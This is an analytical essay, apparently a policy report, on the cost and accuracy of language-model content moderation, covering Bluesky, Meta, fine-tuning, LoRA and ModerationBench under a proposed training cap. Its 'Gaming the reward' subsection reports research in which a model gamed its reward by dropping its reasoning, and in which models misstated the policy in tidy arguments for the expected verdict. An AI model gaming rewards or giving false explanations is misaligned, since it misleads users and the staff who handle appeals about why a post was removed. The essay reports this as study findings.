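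A slower second model greatly improves precision. If it checks the 10,890 flagged posts, confirms 95 percent of the real violations and clears 98 percent of the harmless posts, 855 violations and about 200 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 81 percent, while recall falls to about 86 percent. The second model has to check only about 1 percent of the day's posts. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a harmless post that one model wrongly flags is more likely than most to be wrongly flagged by another.

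Violations on real platforms are about this rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and of violent and graphic content at about 0.2 percent. The Bluesky auditors judged 2.7 percent of random posts unsafe, but they used a broader standard, which counts rudeness as well as pornography that Bluesky permits with a label.

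In 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), users produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and the company removed less than 1 percent of them. More than 90 percent of the removals on Facebook were correct, and more than 87 percent on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91 percent for Facebook and 92 percent for Instagram. Meta says it wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 of all items, which could still mean 100 million mistakes a quarter. Precision also does not measure how many violations the company missed.

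A platform can usually reduce wrongful removals by raising the confidence its systems need before they remove a post, but they will then miss more harmful posts. Meta raised this threshold in early 2025 and switched off some error-prone systems. It reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Engadget reported that violent content and harassment on Facebook then rose, though this may be partly because Meta had also loosened some of its rules.

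Bluesky's moderation has much higher precision than recall. Singh and colleagues agreed with 84 percent of the labels they checked. They sampled each label about equally, but most of the labels Bluesky applies are for pornography, where they agreed every time. Weighted by how often Bluesky uses each label, agreement would be around 95 percent. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of 27 unsafe posts, a recall of 22 percent. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 40 percent, and even 40 percent would be poor.

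To learn why the automated system missed unsafe images, the auditors gathered unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones, and found 36 with unsafe images it had missed. In 22 cases, Hive's classifier had scored the post fairly high, but below Bluesky's threshold. In the other 14, it had given high scores for categories that Bluesky's rules don't cover. Bluesky could therefore have caught these posts with its existing classifier by changing its own rules and accepting more false alarms.

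### What would it cost to have a language model read every post?

Bluesky is a good platform for studying this because its posts are public. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day and 2,600 a minute. They also ran a range of models on 4,000 posts and recorded each model's accuracy, speed and cost.

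Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, handled about 49 posts a minute on one Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip. Each post had text and an image, the prompt included the full policy, and the model worked on 50 posts at a time. Keeping up with Bluesky's 2,600 posts a minute would take about 53 copies, each on its own H200. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip, that would cost about $5,100 a day.

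Running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on the 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. At that rate, running it on all of Bluesky's posts would cost roughly $24,000 to $46,000 a day. The run with the full policy, which is comparable to the Gemma figure, cost about $41. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra cost $63 for the same job.

| Model reading Bluesky's full policy | H200 chips | Cost per day |
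|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, if every post is text only | 38 | $3,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B, if every post has text and one image | 53 | $5,100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | $38,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | $58,000 |

These figures are rough. The Gemma estimates assume that chips run at full capacity all day on steady traffic with no video. If the busiest hours had twice the average traffic, Bluesky would need over 100 chips or have to let posts queue. The figures for Gemini and GPT are probably too high, because half of the test posts were either posts Bluesky had moderated or close lookalikes of them, and these are likely to contain more images than ordinary posts. A large customer might also get a discount. These factors are unlikely to close a sevenfold gap.

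Either option would be expensive for a much bigger platform. Suppose Meta's users produce 200 billion items a quarter, or 2.2 billion a day. At the same speed, Gemma would need about 31,000 H200 chips, at $3 million a day. Gemini at list price would cost $22 million a day, or around $8 billion a year. If a cheaper check first removed 97.5 percent of the items, as happens at TikTok, Gemma would need fewer than 800 chips.

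Smaller models are now cheap enough to run on everything. Engineers at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built a 7-billion-parameter model that describes each video in words for later stages to use. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one H100 chip, slightly older than the H200, processes 5.7 videos a second, and that the model costs $180 per million videos, against $3,444 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 for GPT-4.1. These figures imply a price of about $3.70 per chip-hour, close to the $4 assumed for Bluesky. The model replaced more than 1,000 classifiers, each for a single policy, and freed 1,900 older chips.

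Speed matters as well as money. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the moderation tool of that name, argues that a model slower than 100 milliseconds cannot check posts before they appear without irritating users. The tool responds in under 200 milliseconds on one chip. With Gemma 4 processing 50 posts at a time at 49 a minute, each post would wait about a minute. That delay is acceptable for checks after publication, when some people have already seen the post. Platforms therefore have good reason to use the smallest adequate model for bulk screening, and a cap on training would leave many such models available.

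### Limits that a larger model would not remove

#### Labels and policies

Good labels take a long time to make. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's process. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Each group of reviewers produces a few hundred labels a week, but many labels need several rounds of correction, and each round adds weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the labelling cost at least tenfold.

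A cap would not change those months, so they are not part of the delay it would cause. Better training methods can reduce the number of labels a tool needs, as Meta's experiments aim to do, and a model that reads the policy directly can start with very few. But OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model. A platform also needs labels to test any tool, since it has no other way to know how often the tool is wrong.

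The policies are long, and they change. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and more than 26,000 in Meta's. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that most platforms do not let front-line reviewers use their own discretion, so policy writers keep adding exceptions to cover new cases. Language models help because a company can give them a new policy without retraining them. However, no model can work out what a platform wants if its managers have not decided. Bluesky's definition of rudeness covers disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose", and reasonable people will disagree about which comments that includes.

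#### Disagreement and missing context

The Bluesky auditors disagreed with the platform's moderators on nearly half of the posts labelled rude, partly because 97 percent of those posts were replies and the auditors saw them without the rest of the conversation. Out of context, an insult between friends can look like harassment. Giving a model the whole thread would help more than enlarging a model that sees only the reply, though each check would cost more.

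People sometimes disagree even about the same material. Majumdar and colleagues took posts on which two models disagreed and asked two people which model was right. The two people agreed only somewhat more often than chance. When reviewers are this divided, a model of any size will look wrong to some of them. How reviewers work also affects the statistics. Meta's estimate of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025, and the company attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work.

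#### Money and neglected languages

Moderation earns no direct revenue, and a typical post brings in very little. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that moderation teams rarely get priority access to a company's chips. A platform in that position may be unable to pay for existing models, let alone better ones.

Newer models have eased the limits on language coverage. Meta's previous systems handled about 80 languages, while the new ones cover the languages of 98 percent of people online. More general training probably helped, which supports the objection to a cap. But covering a language is easier than judging content in it well, and the Meta employees who complained about missed nuance said the problem was worse outside English. Improving on that takes people who speak the language to write test cases, explain local slang and handle appeals. A platform with too few of them may not notice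 how often its model is wrong.

### Keeping pace with AI-generated content

Generative AI lets people produce abuse, fraud and junk in huge quantities, and Chakrabarti and colleagues expect moderation to need more automation as a result. A further objection to restrictions is therefore that platforms would fall behind the people producing this material if a pause kept moderation models from improving.

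Platforms receive large volumes of AI-generated content and advertisements for AI tools. In the three months to January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 advertisements, more than 3,700 a day, for "nudify" apps, which use AI to create fake nude images of people without their consent. The music service Deezer reports that AI-generated tracks make up a large share of uploads but only a small share of listening.

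All this material comes from generators that people already have, some of which they can run on their own computers, so a pause on training would not remove it. The volume would probably keep rising as more people learned to use the tools, but this would mainly make moderation more expensive. If AI-generated posts doubled Bluesky's traffic, the platform would need about 106 copies of Gemma instead of 53, with or without a cap on training.

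Newly generated material weakens hash matching, the cheapest defence, because a hash database can stop repeat posts of a known image but has no match for a new one. More of the work then falls on classifiers and language models, which can adapt quickly without a new base model. ByteDance's system can learn to spot a new trend, such as a dangerous challenge spreading among teenagers, from fewer than 50 examples. In a simulated test on dangerous behaviour in schools, adding the 7-billion-parameter model's output raised recall from 57 to 87 percent at the same precision.

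Quality is a more serious concern than volume, because more convincing fakes are harder to catch. If better scam messages and more believable fake accounts depend on stronger general models, a cap that withheld those models would slow both fraudsters and platforms. But a cap at 10^25 FLOP would still allow much better image generators, since the one in the European Commission's worked example took about 10^23 FLOP to train. It would also allow better detectors, which can be smaller still.

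The objection becomes stronger if a restriction applies in only some countries. Developers elsewhere could then release better generators, whose output would reach users everywhere, while platforms in the restricted countries moderated it with older base models. Those platforms might be able to adopt the foreign models, but they would have to trust a foreign developer with their users' posts or wait for one to publish its model's weights.

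## How does fine-tuning fit a small model to one task?

Small general-purpose models moderate content poorly without further training. When Chakrabarti and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, a policy on toxic speech, it caught 96 percent of the violations, but only a third of the posts it flagged broke the policy. Fine-tuning can remove most of these false alarms, sometimes with only a few hundred labelled examples.

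### What changes inside the model

Fine-tuning repeats the procedure that produced the base model, but starts from the base model's parameters and uses different examples. In moderation, an example usually consists of a policy, a post and the correct verdict. Training then goes as follows:

1. The training program runs the policy and the post through the model, which outputs a probability for each possible verdict.
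2. The program computes the error, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct verdict. The error is 0.1 if p is 90 percent and 2.3 if p is 10 percent.
3. It works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
4. It moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then takes the next batch of examples.

The developer ends training when the error on a separate set of posts stops falling, because further training mostly makes the model memorise its examples.

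A network that started from random parameters would have to learn both English and the platform's policy from the labelled posts. It would need many examples just to distinguish "I'll kill you" from "you killed it on stage". A base model can already distinguish them, because the difference helped it predict the next word in trillions of words of text. It only has to learn the platform's policy from the labelled posts.

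Meta wrote in an archived post, *ML Applications*, that its engineers used to spend several months collecting and labelling thousands or even millions of examples before a system could spot a new type of harmful content. They later built a system that started with general training and could adapt to a new type within weeks.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, and storing a full copy for each task is expensive. Most developers of small specialised models therefore use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced.

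A language model keeps most of its parameters in weight matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each matrix W turns one list of numbers into another as the model processes a token. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has n rows and m columns, B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, often 8 or 16. The product BA has the same shape as W but far fewer independent numbers. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly like the base model. The training program then adjusts only A and B.

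Gemma 2 9B, CoPE's base model, represents each token as a list of 3,584 numbers. For a square matrix of that width and a rank of 16, the two methods train very different amounts:

- full fine-tuning: 3,584 × 3,584 = 12,845,056 numbers
- LoRA: 16 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 114,688 numbers

LoRA trains less than 1 percent as many parameters as full fine-tuning does. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, it cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. In tests on four model families, models trained with LoRA did as well as fully fine-tuned ones or better.

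*Customising General Large Language Models for Specialised Emotion Recognition Tasks* (2023) traces LoRA's use of such a small change to an earlier finding about trained language models. Researchers had restricted fine-tuning to a small, randomly chosen set of directions in which the parameters could move together, and the models still learned new tasks well. LoRA's inventors guessed that the useful change to each matrix would be similarly simple.

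Most of the saving is in memory. During training, the program stores three extra numbers for every parameter it adjusts: the current gradient (the result of step 3 above) and two running averages, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains. At four bytes each, these numbers would take 108 gigabytes if training adjusted every parameter of a 9-billion-parameter model, which is more than an Nvidia H100 can hold. If the LoRA matrices amount to 1 percent of the model, the extra numbers take only about 1 gigabyte. The frozen model fits in 18 gigabytes, so a small company can do the work on one rented chip.

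LoRA saves much less compute. The program still has to run every example through the whole model and trace the error back through it. It skips only the calculation of changes to the frozen matrices, which is about a third of the operations. A compute cap would therefore affect LoRA and full fine-tuning almost equally, though fine-tuning a moderation tool takes so little compute with either method that this would rarely matter.

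Once training ends, the developer can add BA to W permanently, and the model then runs as fast as before. The developer can also keep the added matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when needed. Google does this with Gemini Nano, its small model for phones. Google's engineers test each language that a feature supports, then decide whether the feature needs its own adapter (Android Developers Blog, 2025). A platform could likewise run one base model with separate adapters for spam, threats and self-harm.

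### Training a model to use the policy it receives

If all the examples used to fine-tune a model follow one hate-speech policy, the model can score well by learning what typical violations look like, without using the policy's text. Such a model will keep applying the old policy after the platform changes it.

Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE to avoid this. They trained it on the same posts many times, under policies that contradict one another. For example, one hate-speech policy might ban even subtle slights against many groups, while another bans only violent threats against a few. A post containing a subtle slight breaks the first policy and complies with the second. The model can classify the post correctly under both policies only by using the text of each policy.

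For each of seven kinds of harm, the team wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some harms, they also wrote three to five versions of each policy with slightly different definitions, such as removing one group from the protected list. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies for a single harm, each with its own set of labels for the same posts.

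Labelling all this by hand would have taken far too long. The team instead used SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, in a process with several rounds:

1. A person drafts a policy, and Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rewords it as much as possible without changing its meaning.
2. SafetyKit labels the posts twice, once under each wording.
3. People review only the posts whose two labels differ, and choose the label that follows the policy more faithfully.
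4. The team rewrites the policy to remove whatever ambiguity caused the differences, then starts again.

The rounds ended when the two sets of labels matched with an F1 score above 90 out of 100. People then made final corrections to the disputed labels, so most of the labels came from a much larger model. If SafetyKit misjudged a post the same way under both wordings, nobody would have noticed.

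The team then fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on the results using LoRA. Given a policy and a post, the model outputs 1 or 0 to show whether the post breaks the policy. The table gives its F1 scores, out of 100, on posts and policies that the team kept out of training. GPT-4o is a much larger OpenAI model. ShieldGemma is Google's own moderation model, also based on Gemma 2 but trained on a fixed list of harms.

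| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o | ShieldGemma 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 80 | 73 |
| Hate speech, outside test (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 82 | 74 |
| Toxic speech | 90 | 75 | – | 49 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 85 | 64 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 78 | 70 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | 52 | 50 |

CoPE matches or beats GPT-4o on every test, though the team estimates it is about 1 percent of the size. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned small model can perform as well as a 2024 frontier model on clearly written English policies, but weaker evidence for any broader claim.

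The outside test is the most informative because its posts and labels came from other researchers. CoPE only ties with GPT-4o there, and its lead over ShieldGemma shrinks from eleven points to two. CoPE had an advantage on the other tests because the same team produced the training and test labels by the same process. A model trained on such labels will learn the patterns in them, including any that another careful reader would consider mistakes. The team also reports no separate scores for two of its seven harms, violent threats and drug sales.

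The large gap on harassment also needs careful interpretation, because a different prompt might have led GPT-4o to flag more posts. It caught only 17 percent of the harassing posts, but every post it flagged was a real violation. CoPE's score of 73 was its worst, and about three in ten of its harassment flags were wrong.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how CoPE would do against current frontier models. All the tests were in English, although Gemma 2 handles other languages. The team chose policies that suit the method. They left out rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which excludes much misinformation and fraud. They also required that people applying a policy independently agree almost all the time, which Bluesky's rule on rudeness would probably fail.

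### Learning from rewards instead of answers

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the better ones. Liu and colleagues at Meta compared the two methods on three of the company's moderation tasks. They mostly used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts text and images.

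For each post, the program has the model answer several times. Each answer contains some written reasoning and a verdict. The program gives answer i a reward Rᵢ, such as 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model answers eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program then changes the parameters to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

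Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often did as well as models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 100 times fewer labels. Meta usually takes several months to go from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand, so a reduction this large could make a new tool available months earlier. The reduction came from a better way of training a small existing model, so a platform could get the same benefit under a cap on new base models.

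#### Where the gains level off

Performance rose steeply as training grew to 2.4 billion tokens and was roughly flat from 4.8 billion to 9.6 billion. Even the longest of these runs took only about 4 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, or somewhat more counting the compute used to generate the answers. That is far below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval.

Sampling more answers per post also helped, up to a point. Liu and colleagues measured the share of violations the model caught at 90 percent precision. On one task, this share rose from 17 percent with 8 answers per post to 65 percent with 64, then fell to 55 percent with 128. On another, it rose from 53 to 63 percent with 32 answers and hardly changed after that.

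Liu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly works by selecting good answers that a model can already produce, which may explain the levelling-off. On one task, reinforcement learning raised the share of single answers that were correct from 72 to 82 percent. Before training, the model could often reach the right verdict if it had enough attempts, and training made it do so more reliably. If Liu and colleagues are right, the base model limits what this kind of training can achieve. A platform that had reached the limit would need a better base model, and a low enough cap could delay that model.

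#### Gaming the reward

When Liu and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct verdicts, it learned to give them with almost no reasoning. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and its accuracy soon stopped improving. The explanations appeared to contain fewer factual errors as training went on, mainly because they contained fewer statements.

The team added rewards for the right format, explanations of a reasonable length and reasoning that followed the policy. A second language model or human reviewers judged the reasoning. On one task, the full set of rewards raised F1 from 47 to 60 for the Qwen2.5 model and from 49 to 61 for a newer model. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

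Better verdicts also don't guarantee accurate explanations. Models given ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning often misstated the policy in tidy arguments for the expected verdict. A platform that showed such explanations to users, or to staff handling appeals, could mislead them about why it had removed a post.

A model that reasons before answering also tends to report near-total confidence whichever verdict it gives, so a platform can do little to trade missed violations against false alarms by moving its threshold. Liu and colleagues had the model give a first verdict, check a list of specific questions about the post, and then give a final verdict. On one task, this prompt raised the share of violations the model could catch at 90 percent precision from 5 to 59 percent. Such a large improvement from a change in prompting suggests that platforms may be able to get much more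 out of models they already have.

### Choosing which posts to label

A model learns much more from some labelled posts than from others. Liu and colleagues ran a model six times on each of 677 training examples, and its verdicts varied on 61 of them. Reinforcement learning on those 61 alone gave an F1 of 88, compared with 87 for the full set. The team bases its claim of a 100-fold saving in labels on this result, which covers only one task.

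Google Research (2025) published a related method for finding unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a summary of Google's post of the same title, the blogger joejoe1313 (2025) sets out the main steps:

1. A language model with few or no examples to guide it labels a large pool of advertisements.
2. A program groups similar advertisements together, separately for those labelled as violations and those labelled harmless. Where the groups overlap, it picks out advertisements that resemble each other but have different labels.
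3. Human experts label these confusing cases.
4. Google fine-tunes the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process until the model stops getting closer to the experts' judgements.

The model learns to distinguish harmful advertisements from harmless ones by training on similar examples of each, and learns little from those that are obviously harmless.

Google measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

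κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is how often two raters agree and c is how often they would agree by luck. Suppose two raters each mark 5 percent of advertisements as violations. They would agree on 90.5 percent of them even if they picked at random. If they actually agree on 95 percent, kappa is only about 0.47. Perfect agreement gives 1.

The experiment replaced about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with 250 to 450 from experts, collected over five or six rounds. Google tested two sizes of Gemini Nano, each on an easier and a harder task. For the model with 3.25 billion parameters, kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one, an improvement of 55 to 65 percent. The model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well with the expert labels as with the crowd workers' labels, going from 0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task and staying at 0.13 on the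 harder one.

Model size mattered, since only the larger model could make good use of the experts' work. Even its score was well below the experts' agreement with one another, which was around 0.8. But both models are tiny by current standards, so a developer could use one several times larger without coming near any proposed cap.

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title comes from Google's production systems, where quality stayed the same or improved. In the experiment, the reduction was a few hundredfold. Google also replaced crowd workers with experts and random advertisements with borderline ones at the same time, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the gain.

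Real borderline cases can be hard to find, especially for images. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a way to create artificial ones. One AI system proposes a pair of scenes, one on each side of a policy's boundary, an image generator produces them, and several raters vote on the labels. A split vote marks a case that may need an expert's judgement or a clearer policy. The labelled images go into a library that can be used as a reference when the classifier processes similar cases.

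### A tiny classifier on top of a general model

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and train a small classifier on the embeddings that the model produces. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even when they use different words or languages.

Singapore's government technology agency uses this approach in LionGuard 2, which screens text going into and out of government chatbots and other services. Singaporeans often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one sentence, with local slang that foreign moderation tools miss. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) sent each text to an OpenAI embedding model, which returns 3,072 numbers, and trained a classifier with only 850,000 parameters on those numbers. The classifier takes up 3.2 megabytes, and they can retrain it in under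 two minutes on an ordinary processor.

The team trained the model on 26,207 texts, mostly comments from local forums. To label the texts, they compared six commercial language models with six human annotators and used the three models that matched the annotators most closely.

On RabakBench, a Singaporean test set, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88 on Singlish, a local mixture based on English, while the best of six competing systems, from Amazon, scored 70. LionGuard 2 scored 88 on one of Chinese and Malay and 78 on the other, but two of the paper's tables conflict on which score belongs to which language. In Tamil it scored 67, behind a Google system at 73. Some of its lead is probably due to the test using the same categories of harm as LionGuard 2, while the researchers had to map the other systems' categories onto them.

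The classifier's results on general English tests were mixed. It caught every unsafe prompt in one set, but on OpenAI's moderation test, none of its six competitors scored below its F1 of 71. The classifier is specialized, and most of its advantage comes from local data. It averaged an F1 of 80 when trained only on Singaporean comments, 45 when trained only on public English data, and 82 when trained on both.

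The team also tried fine-tuning a larger model, Meta's 8-billion-parameter moderation model Llama Guard 3. It scored 55 on the Singlish test as released and 90 after the team fine-tuned it with LoRA on local data. An early version of LionGuard 2 scored 86 on the same test. Fine-tuning Llama Guard took 16 hours on a data-centre chip, while the small classifier took 60 seconds on a processor, so the team chose the classifier.

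LionGuard 2 still depends on a capable general model. When Tan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's embeddings with those of five other models, the best of the five scored 64 on Singlish, compared with 88 for OpenAI's. All the embedding models did poorly on Tamil, and adding machine-translated Tamil examples made the results worse. If OpenAI changed or withdrew its model, the agency would have to retrain the classifier, which might become much less accurate.

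A cap could in principle delay an embedding model that handled Tamil better than the existing one, which would remain available. The delay would probably be short, possibly shorter than the time it takes to find good Tamil text, because embedding models can be small. One that the team tested has 600 million parameters, and MIRI's draft would allow a developer to train a successor of that size, with approval, even on tens of trillions of tokens.

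### Where fine-tuning fails

#### New kinds of harm

A fine-tuned model is least reliable on posts unlike its training examples. Chakrabarti and colleagues review research showing that moderation models are often overconfident on unfamiliar or deliberately disguised material. This is particularly harmful on a platform that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, because the reviewers never see the model's confident mistakes.

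Platforms can respond to new kinds of bad advertisement without fine-tuning the model again. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches a library of labelled examples for ones similar to the advertisement under review and adds them to the model's prompt. When a new kind of bad advertisement appears, staff can add examples of it to the library, and Google can start enforcing against it within days.

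A base model's general knowledge also goes out of date. If a cap kept a platform on a 2026 model for years, the model would not recognise later slang, public figures or conspiracy theories. The platform could fix much of this by training the model further on recent text, which even MIRI's draft would permit.

#### Changed policies

Models trained on a fixed list of harms do badly when a platform adds a new one. Chakrabarti and colleagues left Llama Guard and ShieldGemma out of comparisons on harms outside those models' lists because the scores were so poor. CoPE can follow a revised policy at once, but the team expects this to work mainly for policies that fall between the extremes in CoPE's training data. A platform that wrote a rule about an entirely different subject, such as dangerous medical advice, would have to test the model again and might need to train it further.

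Small differences in a policy's wording can change a model's verdicts, even if the model handles new policies well. The CoPE team's method of comparing two versions of each policy could help platforms find such problems before they publish a rule.

#### Different results from the same data

Fine-tuning involves some randomness, such as the order of the training examples. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Chakrabarti and colleagues, found that changing only the random starting number can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different verdicts on the same posts. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time could disagree on as many as one post in five. Whether a post stays up may therefore depend on which training run the company kept.

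A larger base model might reduce these disagreements by making fewer mistakes, but a platform can also deal with them directly. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat five times with different random numbers. The platform could run all five versions on the small share of posts that its first check flags, and send a person the posts on which the versions disagree.

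## Do the largest models moderate content better than small ones?

Small open-weight models now moderate ordinary posts almost as well as the commercial frontier models researchers have compared them with, though the main comparison left out the largest models. Fine-tuning a model or giving it a fuller statement of the platform's policy has often improved results more than using a larger model. Larger models do seem to be better at some harder tasks, such as judging posts in less common languages or resisting users who try to trick the system.

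### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built ModerationBench from the 4,000 Bluesky posts on which they measured speed and cost. It has four groups of 1,000 posts:

- **Random posts:** people judged 2.7 percent of them unsafe.
- **Moderated posts:** Bluesky had already labelled these, and they are spread evenly over nine kinds of harm. People judged 84 percent unsafe.
- **Near-moderated posts:** Bluesky had left these alone, but they closely resemble the moderated ones. People judged 35 percent unsafe.
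- **Safe posts:** these come from verified accounts of news outlets, universities, governments and similar bodies. People judged none unsafe.

Two of the researchers judged every post separately under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. Each model then received the posts, including any images, along with some or all of Bluesky's policy. Every row of the table except the last shows results with the full policy. The counts are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall. They fit 24 unsafe random posts rather than 27, which suggests that a few posts dropped out before the models judged them.

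| System | Unsafe random posts caught, of 24 | False alarms, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, near-moderated posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 22 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15 | 19 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14 | 31 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
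| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 0.53 |

Bluesky's zero in the last column is there by design, because the researchers chose posts that Bluesky had not labelled.

Neither commercial model is its maker's largest. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as a "balanced model for everyday work" and Sol as the flagship. Both commercial models ran at a medium level of reasoning. Sol might have done better than Terra, so the results don't show whether the most capable models of 2026 moderate better than small ones. But Terra caught fewer violations than Gemma or Qwen and raised more false alarms, so a commercial model can do worse than a free one that fits on a single chip.

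All four of these models had an F1 of 0.92 on the moderated posts. This is weak evidence of their ability, because 84 percent of the posts were unsafe and flagging every post would have scored 0.91. None of the four flagged any of the safe posts, which were probably too easy to show which models were better. The random and near-moderated posts are the useful tests.

### How much is Gemini's lead worth?

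Gemini and Gemma each caught 16 of the 24 unsafe random posts, so Gemini leads only because it raised 13 false alarms and Gemma raised 22. Whether chance could explain that difference depends on how many false alarms the two models shared. If all 13 of Gemini's were also among Gemma's 22, equally good models would show a difference this large in fewer than one in 200 tests. If they shared none, it would happen in about one in six.

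The near-moderated posts make it less likely that Gemini's higher precision on the random posts was luck. They include about 350 unsafe posts, and each model caught nearly nine in ten of them. Gemma raised roughly 100 false alarms and Gemini 75, so Gemini is probably more precise, though by a smaller margin than the random posts suggest.

The two models had equal recall on this test, but it included only 24 unsafe posts. A model that caught 16 of them could have a true recall anywhere from about 45 to 84 percent, so one of the two could still be noticeably better at finding violations in ordinary traffic.

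Taken at face value, the results for a million random posts would be:

| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Violations missed | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| False alarms | 22,000 | 13,000 |

Neither model could safely remove posts on its own, because more than half of Gemma's flags and nearly half of Gemini's would be wrong. A platform would need a second check with either model, but the better one would leave fewer posts to check.

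On Bluesky, which has 3.7 million posts a day, Gemini would raise about 34,000 fewer false alarms daily than Gemma. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, assume that a human moderator checks 100 short posts an hour for $20. At that rate, having moderators clear Gemma's extra false alarms would cost about $7,000 a day, while running Gemini on every post would cost about $33,000 a day more than running Gemma. Posts with images take longer to check, but moderators would have to slow to about 20 posts an hour before Gemini became the cheaper choice.

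Bluesky could also have Gemini check only the posts that Gemma flags, about 4 percent of the total. That would cost around $1,500 a day and might remove many of the false alarms. A platform that wants a frontier model's precision needs to use it on only a small share of posts.

#### Adoption mattered more than size

Bluesky's own system scored 0.22, which was 0.30 below the two best open models. Those models scored only 0.08 below Gemini, the best commercial model. Bluesky could therefore have improved its score nearly four times as much by adopting a free model as by then switching from that model to Gemini.

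The comparison is a little unfair to Bluesky. Its system caught three violations with no false alarms, which may be what the company wants, and its moderators do not have to agree with the researchers about what counts as rude. However, the difference between 3 and 16 violations is unlikely to be due to chance, and the near-moderated posts include hundreds more that the system missed.

The instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Adding detailed rules to the bare list of labels roughly halved how often models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25 percent, compared with Gemini's lead of about 17 percent over Gemma. A platform can make that improvement by writing detailed rules, without changing models.

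#### Is 0.60 good enough?

A supporter of larger models could reply that even Gemini, the best performer, missed a third of the violations. A platform that insisted on catching nine in ten with few false alarms would have to wait for a better system. If that system is a much larger model, a cap on training could delay it for as long as the cap lasts.

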